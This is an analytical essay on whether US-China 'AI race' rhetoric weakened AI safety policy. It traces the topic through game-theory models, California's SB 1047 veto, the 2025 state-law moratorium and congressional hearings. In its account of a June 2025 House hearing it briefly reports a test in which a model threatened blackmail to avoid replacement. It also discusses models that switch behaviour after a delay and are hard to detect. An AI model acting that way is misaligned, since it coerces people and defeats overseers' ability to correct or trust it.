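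The model also supports the best safety argument for chip controls. They widen the gap between the leader and its rivals, so the leader can be more careful without falling behind. But the leader might not use a larger lead that way.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams or more information about capabilities can also increase the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. The two claims are compatible, because a team could publish what it knows about hazards without revealing how far ahead it is.

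The model assumes that there is one winner, whose AI transforms the world, and that more safety always means slower progress. It also assumes that teams choose only once, with no regulator and no way to make an agreement. It does not distinguish between Chinese and American rivals.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *To regulate or not* (2019) models development as a series of rounds in which unsafe teams move faster but risk setting themselves back. In this model, whether regulation helps depends partly on how near the finish is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a rival's determination to race should not be treated as fixed, because racing makes the rival more likely to race too.

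*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* adds some evidence from people. Its participants were paired and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a private risk, with a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers conclude that early momentum, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind encouraged unsafe choices. But every pair was racing, and the groups differed only in maximum risk, so the experiment can't show how much the competition itself added. The risk also fell only on the participant who took it, while in the 2016 model a disaster hits everyone.

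### The warning about the rhetoric itself

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) extended earlier concerns about an AI race to talk of a race, which it treated as a separate source of risk. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the paper in November 2017, four months after China's plan. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict would become more likely. They accepted that the language reflected real changes, including competition for scarce researchers and China's announced ambitions, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

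CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued to a foreign-policy audience that each country was in less danger from falling behind than from everyone rushing out unsafe systems because they believed they were in a race.

These warnings are useful because they came before the deregulation of 2025 and so could not have been fitted to it. But they are predictions about safety, and the American decisions that followed the race talk were mostly about money and chips.

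### What the decisions of the period can show

The framing came before the October 2022 controls, and officials publicly gave the American lead as a reason for them. It is less clear whether the framing came before the spending. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* notes that the commission was asking Congress to fund chip programmes that a defence act had already authorized the previous December, before the final report appeared. The commission's earlier advice may have helped, but so may a chip shortage that, by Schmidt and Work's own figure, cost one American car company $2.5 billion. The commission also asked for a fivefold increase in military AI budgets, but according to Transformer the Pentagon's request rose only from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

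In May 2020 the Trump administration restricted the Chinese company Huawei's access to chips made with American equipment, mainly because it was worried about the security of telecoms networks. Washington was therefore willing to cut off a Chinese company's chip supply without an argument about AI. The AI race probably does more to explain why the 2022 controls singled out chips for training AI than why the United States used chip controls at all.

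None of these decisions weakened a frontier safety policy, because no company had published one. The few safety decisions that AI companies made in these years don't fit the prediction well. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because of possible misuse. OpenAI had few commercial products to protect at the time, so neither decision required it to give up much, and both are weak evidence of how it would behave under pressure.

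The race argument could still have harmed safety by preventing rules that Congress or federal agencies would otherwise have written. Siegel believes the race did something like this by turning a growing movement for AI ethics into voluntary "responsible AI" programmes. One possible example is the ethical principles for military AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, which Schmidt's own advisory board had proposed. They could be a weak substitute for binding rules, or more than the Pentagon would otherwise have adopted. Choosing between these explanations would require finding a binding proposal that lost support because of China.

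The European Commission proposed binding AI rules in April 2021, when fear of losing to China influenced policy less in Brussels than in Washington. But the European Union may simply regulate technology more than the United States does. It had adopted a strict privacy law in 2016, a year before China's AI plan, while the United States had no equivalent.

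## 2023 and 2024: first safety commitments and California's SB 1047

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the end of 2023 there were frontier safety policies for race talk to weaken or strengthen.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would have their own staff and outside experts test their models before release, and that they would protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Two months later Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training if its safeguards were not adequate for a model's dangerous capabilities. (It removed that promise in February 2026.) OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, under which it would release a model only if it rated the remaining risk "medium" or lower. Google DeepMind published its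 Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI, agreed to publish similar policies and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set.

These promises were voluntary, but President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. So a safety requirement did take effect on security grounds, although Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

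The legal basis doesn't show that fear of China produced the order. In an article that Transformer quotes, Axios reporters came closer to claiming that it did, writing that the Biden team's every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch." That is hard to believe of the whole order, which also dealt with discrimination by landlords and employers.

### Four arguments for beating China

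The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" and wanted America to adopt the technology as fast as it could. But earlier in the essay he had already dismissed the usual worries about AI, including human extinction and mass unemployment. A reader who accepted those arguments would oppose safety regulation even if China had no AI industry.

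Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the dangers of AI much more seriously. In *Situational Awareness* he argued that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electricity supply. But he also wanted AI companies to guard their secrets far better. He thought a comfortable American lead would give developers time to make their systems safe, which fits the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model. He also had money at stake. Shortly after publishing, he launched a hedge fund that, according to Transformer, invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

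Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, crediting the idea to a draft from the RAND think tank. A group of democracies would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer other countries a share of the benefits for moving towards democracy, and back the offer with the threat of military superiority. At the time, Anthropic had made the most explicit promise to pause of any AI company.

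In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to report on relations with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI first.

| Date | Safety commitment | Argument for beating China |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | | Andreessen's essay |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies' promises to the White House | |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | |
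| 30 October 2023 | Biden's executive order | |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies' promises in Seoul | |
| June 2024 | | *Situational Awareness* |
| October 2024 | | Amodei's "entente" |
| November 2024 | | The commission's Manhattan Project proposal |

Three of the four arguments came after all six commitments, so they can't have affected those commitments. But race talk in general was already common in Washington by 2023, and it evidently did not stop companies from making commitments.

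These promises are only modest evidence against the view that racing weakens safety, because they may have required little change from companies at the time. In a letter to a California senator, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the federal provisions it had agreed to follow "reinforced our existing practices." Companies also had other reasons to make promises, since ChatGPT had alarmed the public and voluntary promises are a common way to delay legislation.

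### Six Senate hearings

Congress passed no AI safety law in 2023 or 2024, but a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six "Oversight of AI" hearings with 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented and grouped passages from the hearings into themes. Three beliefs recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building technology that serves the country's values and interests. Leach calls the last "AI nationalism".

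Speakers mentioned China for different purposes. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of DeepMedia, warned senators not to copy China's state-driven regulation, but added that "something needs to be done." He was using China as an example of bad regulation more than as a competitor. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, came closer to the race argument when he asked senators to balance concerns about security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead." Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values and asked how to promote AI that strengthens democracy. His concern could equally support regulating American AI or not regulating it.

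Leach concludes that AI nationalism "works to foreclose opportunities for critique." Leach supports this with selected examples rather than counts, so the study can't show how common the China argument was. It also doesn't compare the testimony with what the senators later did. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the paper's appendix lists only eight of the 21 solely in that category. Several others, such as former OpenAI employee William Saunders, had left the industry and came to criticise it.

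Leach's conclusion doesn't fit well with what the subcommittee's leaders did in the meantime. In September 2023 its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most capable models. Their outline also included export controls against China. It never became law, but it shows that two senators could worry about China and still want much stricter regulation than existed. Blumenthal did tell a hearing that a pause in AI development would not happen, but in the passage Leach quotes he was talking about commercial competition, which he compared to a gold rush, and did not mention China.

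### What SB 1047 would have required

California's SB 1047 is a better test because legislators and a governor had to decide on it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that passed a computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune (adapt with further training). The computing threshold came from Biden's order (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

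CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the bill's requirements for developers. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant roughly a mass-casualty weapon or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, and leave employees free to report dangers. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

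Wiener softened the bill in August, after the Senate passed it and before the Assembly voted. He did so in response to industry advice, according to *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024). He dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and developers would no longer have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But the new text also brought the first audits forward from 2028 to 2026. The cuts addressed complaints about liability and bureaucracy, but they would have done little to satisfy anyone whose real objection was that California should not burden American companies during a race with China.

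### Who used the China argument

The bluntest was the website that Andreessen's firm paid for, stopsb1047.com, which also urged Californians to contact their Assembly members. Fortune (2024) reported that by July other opponents were warning that China would take the lead, and complaining that the bill was vague, would hurt startups and open-source developers, and would make companies liable for what customers did with their models.

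OpenAI's letter to Wiener of 21 August mainly argued for federal regulation. It mentioned China once, saying that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage "against countries like China". Other opponents referred more generally to security or foreign rules. SIIA and CTA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from two technology trade groups, warned of harm to national security. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* presented Europe as the example to avoid and complained that some of the bill's mandates went beyond the European Union's AI Act.

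Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat and the senior member of her party on the House science committee, criticized the bill in a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said that the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support the bill's requirements, that the bill neglected present harms such as discrimination, and that it would lead developers to stop releasing open-source models. She also worried about "U.S. competitiveness in AI" but did not mention China.

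Twelve days later, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another Silicon Valley Democrat in Congress, wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They repeated the objections about science and open source, argued that Congress should handle the matter, and added near the end that America's lead over China was "by no means guaranteed".

Lofgren had publicly opposed the bill, with detailed reasons, before she publicly mentioned China. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that she added the China argument to a position she already held, since "competitiveness" may have meant China to her all along. The evidence is still stronger than in most cases, because there are two dated statements by the same legislator about the same bill.

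### Who supported it

The bill's supporters included the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Wiener explained his reason to TechCrunch: "Let's not wait for something bad to happen" (quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, opened with a warning from current and former employees of AI companies that the risks ranged from deeper inequality to human extinction.

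Wiener, like his opponents, appealed to national security. In a statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces, he cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant defence secretary responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. He also answered the claim that companies would leave California. The bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its head office to Texas. He wrote to Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that innovation and safety were "complementary".

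Anthropic is the most useful comparison with OpenAI because both companies believed that America had to stay ahead of China, but they took different positions on the bill. On the same day that OpenAI wrote to oppose it, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Less than two months later, he published his proposal for an entente against authoritarian rivals.

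Anthropic already did most of what the bill required, but that does not fully explain its position, because OpenAI had a safety framework too. Wiener replied to OpenAI that the bill only required large labs to do what they had already promised. Meta had a clearer commercial reason to object than either company, because it gave away its model weights and could not control what other people did with them.

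### The votes

The California Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024, the same day as the Seoul commitments. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then approved the changes by 30 to 9.

The second Senate vote was closer than the first, mostly because of senators who had not voted in May. Of the 40 senators, the number not voting fell from seven to one, while the number in support fell by only two. The campaign about China took place between the votes, but so did the rest of the opposition's campaign and the amendments to the bill. The amendments may have gained the bill some votes while the campaign lost it others.

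In the Assembly, Democrats voted 46 to 7 for the bill and Republicans voted 9 to 2 against it, based on the names listed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). Another 13 members who had answered the roll that morning did not vote. The Republican opposition needs no explanation specific to this bill, since 13 Republicans and no Democrats had voted against a local government bill earlier that day.

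Two of the seven Democrats, Evan Low and Luz Rivas, were running for the seats in Congress that Eshoo and Tony Cárdenas were about to leave. Both Eshoo and Cárdenas had signed a letter on 15 August asking Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The overlap could be a coincidence, or Low and Rivas may have been paying attention to national Democrats, or to the same donors and voters. The roll call doesn't show which explanation is right.

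The same afternoon, the Assembly voted 73 to 0 for SB 942, which requires large providers of generative AI to help people identify AI-made content, so it wasn't generally reluctant to regulate AI. SB 1047 was controversial because of what it required of developers, but a comfortable majority voted for it despite the China argument.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main objections. The first was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The second was that it ignored how people used a model and would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted regulation based on evidence about how AI was developing.

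In his message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom did not mention China or any other foreign competitor. The only race he mentioned was the "race to regulate" a young technology. He boasted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about curtailing innovation.

Newsom also rejected the main argument in OpenAI's letter. He disagreed with people who said that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He thought that a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act.

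Leaving China out of a public message is usually weak evidence about a politician's motives. In Newsom's case it is slightly stronger evidence, because OpenAI, Lofgren and Eshoo had all sent him copies of letters that made the China argument, and repeating it would have given a Democratic governor a patriotic justification for siding with the technology industry. However, a governor who wanted to look independent of that industry had some reason not to repeat its argument.

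### Other explanations for the veto

Industry lobbying is the obvious alternative explanation for the governor's veto of SB 1047. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes lengthy letters to lawmakers from Meta, Microsoft and Google. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) also lists the startup investor Y Combinator and a number of AI startups as critics. These companies employ many Californians and pay a lot of tax in the state, so a governor could easily give way to them without caring whether China or the United States was ahead in AI. But some of them were also making the China argument, so the effect of lobbying is hard to separate from the effect of race talk.

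Newsom's own explanation for the veto, the bill's thresholds, is harder to accept in full. His objection that small models can be dangerous is a reason for the law to cover more systems, while his objection that it burdens harmless uses is a reason to cover fewer. In September 2025 he also signed California's SB 53, which again selects models by the computing power used to train them, so he can't have found a size threshold unacceptable in itself. SB 53's requirements are much lighter, which suggests that he objected more to SB 1047's requirements than to how it selected models.

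National politicians probably mattered too. Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) calls it unusual for members of Congress to get involved in a dispute over a state bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* names Ro Khanna and Scott Peters among those who asked for a veto. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed".

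The veto message shows a small trace of this influence. On 7 August Lofgren told Wiener that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used exactly those words in September when he praised the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. The match could come from a shared source or from staff who talked to each other, but it is unlikely to be pure chance. Newsom also shared Lofgren's demand for better evidence and her doubts about the bill's focus.

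If Newsom's staff drew on Lofgren's objections, they took their wording from the letter that did not mention China. She welcomed the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and again asked for empirical evidence and federal action.

The China argument may still have helped defeat SB 1047 in ways the veto message doesn't show, for example by making it easier for Democrats in Congress to oppose a safety bill from their own party. But it is hard to argue that it decided Newsom's veto, because he later signed SB 53 when politicians and companies were using the argument far more often than in 2024.

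## 2025: the White House, Congress and the states

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. On the same day, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, adapt and sell. DeepSeek (2025) rated R1 "on par with OpenAI-o1", one of the strongest American models at the time. Within ten days, Trump's advisers cited R1 as proof that he was right to revoke the order.

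### Why R1 did not cause the repeal

Trump had promised the repeal more than a year before DeepSeek released R1. At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, he said, "I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order", and promised to do it on his first day (Washington Examiner, *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*). The rally was in December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order (Washington Times, 2024). The Republican Party (2024) repeated the promise in its platform the following July.

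| Date | Event | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Trump promises to cancel the order | Government use of AI to censor speech |
| July 2024 | Republican platform promises repeal | The order "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order; DeepSeek releases R1 | Diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy |
| 27 January 2025 | David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defends the repeal | R1 and competition with China |

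The platform's paragraph on AI does not mention China, though elsewhere in the platform the party promised to end China's favoured trade status and stop Chinese purchases of American property.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order as one of 78 items listed in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). In its statement of purpose, he complained about diversity policies, the border and "climate extremism", but did not mention AI or China. Three days later he issued a second order, this one on AI. Fortune (2025) reported that in it he wrote of maintaining global leadership and of AI systems "free from ideological bias".

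R1 was released too late to have caused the repeal, but an older version of the China argument could still have contributed. The Washington Examiner noted in 2024 that critics of Biden's order were warning that it put American dominance over rivals like China at risk. Some of those critics may have influenced the campaign. Still, when Trump and his party explained the promise to voters, they talked about censorship and left-wing ideas.

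### What people did with R1

Most Americans noticed R1 a week after its release. On 27 January, US stocks lost more than $1 trillion, and Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sacks wrote that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (the full post is in Quartz). The next day Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said Biden's officials had "sat on their hands" while China developed the model, and credited Trump with rolling back regulations, as ThePrint reported.

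Both claims have problems. Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025) pointed out that Biden had repeatedly restricted Chinese access to advanced chips to preserve the American lead. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) noted that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for its own AI companies, so Sacks was wrong to suggest that only American companies faced such rules.

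Trump was much less alarmed than his staff. When a reporter asked whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, he said no and called it "a very good development" because it would make AI cheaper (Internet Governance Project, 2025). Since he was pleased about R1, it seems unlikely to have been the reason for his AI policy. Leavitt also gave a broader argument for deregulation at the same briefing, presenting the repeal of Biden's regulations in general as a way to lower the cost of living (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karoline Leavitt*, 2025).

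Within days of R1's release, Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who had proposed licensing AI developers in 2023, introduced a bill to cut American ties with Chinese AI. Supporters of chip controls quoted DeepSeek's admission that access to chips was its biggest bottleneck, while critics said that the controls had only forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat American systems on several benchmarks in July 2026, Sacks again warned that the United States could lose the race, in support of the hands-off approach to regulation that he already favoured (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)).

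### Vance in Paris

On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in The Spectator's *Read*). This is probably the year's best-known quotation supporting the view that racing weakens safety, though the rest of the speech fits that view less well.

Vance's complaint about safety rules was aimed mainly at Europe. Adamson and Madhani (2025) described his warning about "excessive regulation" as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. Vance also suspected that large companies ask for safety rules to keep out smaller ones. He said that "hostile foreign adversaries" used AI to censor speech and spy on people, and promised to block them (Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He then turned to protecting American chips and AI from theft, which is redirection. He talked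 about winning, so the race was in the background throughout, but he mostly kept his case against safety rules separate from his case against authoritarian governments.

In an approving opinion piece, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, Hodges (2025) wrote that the speech targeted the European Union, big technology companies and the Chinese Communist Party. Hodges also quoted Vance's caveat that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

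Vance had other reasons to hold these views. During the campaign, six months before R1's release, Fortune (2024) reported that his ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted less AI regulation influenced his thinking.

### The Safety Institute gets a new name

On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The institute had tested companies' models under voluntary agreements since 2024. Lutnick said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, which would no longer limit innovators.

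The new name dropped the word "safety", but much of the work continued. Lutnick told CAISI to keep making voluntary agreements with companies and to test whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. He also gave it more work on foreign systems, including checking them for back doors. In September CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it found less capable and much easier to hijack than American ones.

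The rivalry with China probably helped CAISI survive. The administration distrusted the phrase "AI safety" but still wanted to know what Chinese models could do, and largely the same people can test both Chinese and American models. But surviving this way meant a narrower agenda, with little room left for harms such as discrimination.

### The AI Action Plan

The second January order had given officials 180 days to write a plan, and they published it on 23 July as "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". It contains more than 90 recommended actions, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. OpenAI and other companies had sent in proposals.

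America's AI Action Plan used the race framing to justify changes in all three directions. It weakened commitments by recommending a review of investigations the Federal Trade Commission began under Biden and by proposing to steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules. It also recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

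However, America's AI Action Plan also called for research into how AI systems work internally and how to control them, and for CAISI to evaluate the strongest models for national security risks. It proposed that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, to stop people from using an AI model's advice to order the parts of a virus. It also redirected some safety work toward China by proposing to check the location of advanced chips and test Chinese models for Communist Party censorship.

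The race framing does not account for all of the plan's safety content. The DNA screening policy, for example, grew out of the Biden order that Trump had revoked, and officials gave it a new justification. The plan also did not require any company to test a model before releasing it.

### A ten-year ban on state AI laws

The year's most important fight was over a proposal to bar states for ten years from enforcing most laws that specifically regulate AI. Congress had no comparable federal rules ready, so the ban would have removed duties without replacing them. SB 1047's successors in California and New York would have been unenforceable until 2035.

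From the start, people who invoked China were involved in the push to ban state AI rules. In March Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that the United States must "win the battle against China" and would not be competitive if it regulated like Europe or California. On 8 April, at a House science subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute offered an eight-part agenda for beating China. The fifth part was a national framework to preempt or pause state AI rules. In May Guthrie's committee put the ban into the Republicans' budget bill.

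Guthrie's case passes the hoop test because he led the committee that made the decision and gave China as a reason weeks beforehand. But he is also a Republican who generally favours lighter regulation, and the industry wanted the ban.

Thierer had proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, eight months before R1, in an article on the reading list attached to Thierer (2025), in *Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*. So DeepSeek gave him a new argument for a policy he already wanted. In the same testimony he mentioned the burden on small developers and cited earlier federal moratoria, including a 1998 one on discriminatory internet taxes. He also noted that Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, had endorsed the learning period idea. Polis wanted help with a complicated AI law he had signed, a reason that didn't depend on China.

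Ted Cruz was the main advocate in the Senate. At his 8 May hearing, "Winning the AI Race", he asked Sam Altman of OpenAI whether he would support a ten-year "learning period" for state regulation. Altman wasn't sure what that meant, but he liked the idea of a single light-touch federal approach. Three days later Guthrie's committee published its text.

The American Edge Project, a group that Meta has funded, made the same case to the public in advertisements. It had warned since 2020 that regulating American technology companies would help China, and it applied that message to AI. Much larger sums came after the ban failed. In August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped back Leading the Future, a political action committee that started with more than $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that would let China gain the lead in AI. Meta set up its own committees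 for state elections. In November, two former members of Congress announced a rival group, Public First, to support candidates who want AI safeguards.

### Why the House vote tells us little

The House passed the budget bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. It was more than a thousand pages long and covered taxes, Medicaid, immigration and energy. Almost every Republican voted for it and every Democrat who voted was against it, as one would expect even without the AI provision.

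Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said in June that she had not known about the ban on state AI laws when she voted for the bill, so she could not have weighed those laws against competition with China. She said she would have voted no if she had known. The bill passed by one vote, so her no would have defeated it that day.

### How the Senate reached 99 to 1

Republicans were using a procedure called reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need to end debate. Its rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget. A plain ban on state laws would probably have broken those rules, so Cruz rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. A state that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws.

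This kept the ban in the bill but gave senators a new reason to dislike it. Rural states needed the broadband money, and people disagreed about whether the condition would apply only to a new $500 million fund or also to the existing programme, worth over $42 billion. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, asked Cruz to clarify the text.

Opponents had several other reasons, none of them about China. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected in May, and 17 Republican governors asked Senate leaders to drop the ban in late June. The governors thought states should be able to make their own laws. Parents' groups worried about chatbots and children. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect a state law against using AI to imitate musicians' voices.

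On 29 June Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. The exemption would not have covered laws that placed an "undue" burden on AI, and critics said this would let companies challenge nearly any of the child safety and likeness laws. Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day and moved to strike the whole provision. Cruz blamed the defeat on those who he said hated the ban, including China, Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader.

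Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove Cruz's proposal. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

Although the vote concerned only the ban, it can't mean that 99 senators opposed the ban. Once the deal had collapsed, supporters had nothing to gain from defending the ban in public, and they could avoid attack advertisements about children by joining the majority. If the Senate had voted on the compromise two days earlier, the result might have been close.

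The negotiations are better evidence than the vote tally. Cruz offered Blackburn concessions on children, artists and the length of the ban, which suggests he thought those issues could win votes. He had been making the China argument for months and evidently still lacked a secure majority.

The ban's Republican opponents were also worried about China. Hawley, one of the ban's loudest critics, had responded to R1 with one of the year's harshest anti-China bills, and Blackburn had spent years campaigning against Chinese technology companies. Both could believe that the United States was in a serious contest with China without concluding that Tennessee or Missouri should stop regulating AI. The China argument may have helped to get the ban into the House bill, where few people noticed it, but it was not enough to keep the ban in the legislation once senators had to defend it by itself.

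### The hearing of 25 June

Six days before the Senate vote, the House's China committee held the hearing introduced earlier, on why American AI must lead. There were some demands for deregulation, but members and witnesses also cited the rivalry with China when asking for tests, safety standards and even talks with Beijing.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that the United States was in two races. One was the familiar contest for commercial, military and diplomatic advantage, which he wanted America to win. The other was a race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He called this one "humanity against time", because whichever country built such a system might lose control of it.

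The distinction matters for safety policy because going faster helps in the contest with China but could be disastrous in the race to superintelligence. In written testimony published by the U.S. House of Representatives, Beall compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis and wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He thought a treaty with China might be necessary, provided each side could verify what the other was doing. When he spoke to the committee, he left out the line about survival and the word "treaty", and asked instead for a "narrow dialogue". He may have thought this was as much as a China committee would accept.

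Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said that winning was necessary but not sufficient and that "we have to get safety right". He told the committee about a test in which Anthropic's own model had threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced. He later said that nobody would want such a system designing its successor, so companies had to solve the safety problems of automated AI research or "you will lose the race." Clark was using the race as a reason for safety work, nearly the opposite of what Sacks had done with R1.

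Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, called safety and speed "conflicting values" and asked how much safety work might make America lose its lead. Clark replied that airbags and seat belts had helped to sell cars, and that he saw no trade-off so far. Thomas Mahnken, the defence analyst, disagreed and said too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow America down. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risks. China's safety rules, which Meyer had pointed out in January, are some evidence against this. Fox Business' report on the hearing, *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, centred on Johnson's question and repeated Mahnken's suspicion without mentioning those rules.

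The hearing was about beating China, but none of the three witnesses gave the ban on state laws unqualified support. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked them how the ban would affect the competition. Mahnken wanted more details before answering. Beall said that thousands of state bills would slow America down, but that the public wanted guardrails. He said the ideal would be federal safety rules combined with preemption. Clark also preferred a federal framework, but told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, that without one "we should retain optionality to do something at the State level."

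Republicans also asked about dangers in the technology itself. Neal Dunn of Florida brought up the blackmail test, and Clark told him not to worry, because companies were doing this research and publishing it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could act one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark said this was possible and very hard to detect, and Dunn answered, "I am not sure I feel a lot better". Nathaniel Moran of Texas said that American innovators would probably win if the government got out of their way. A few minutes later he asked where the red line was. Beall put it at the point where an AI system could build its own successors, and Moran agreed.

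The hearing is a good counterexample to the claim that framing AI as a race with China always weakens safety, but there are two reasons not to give it too much weight.

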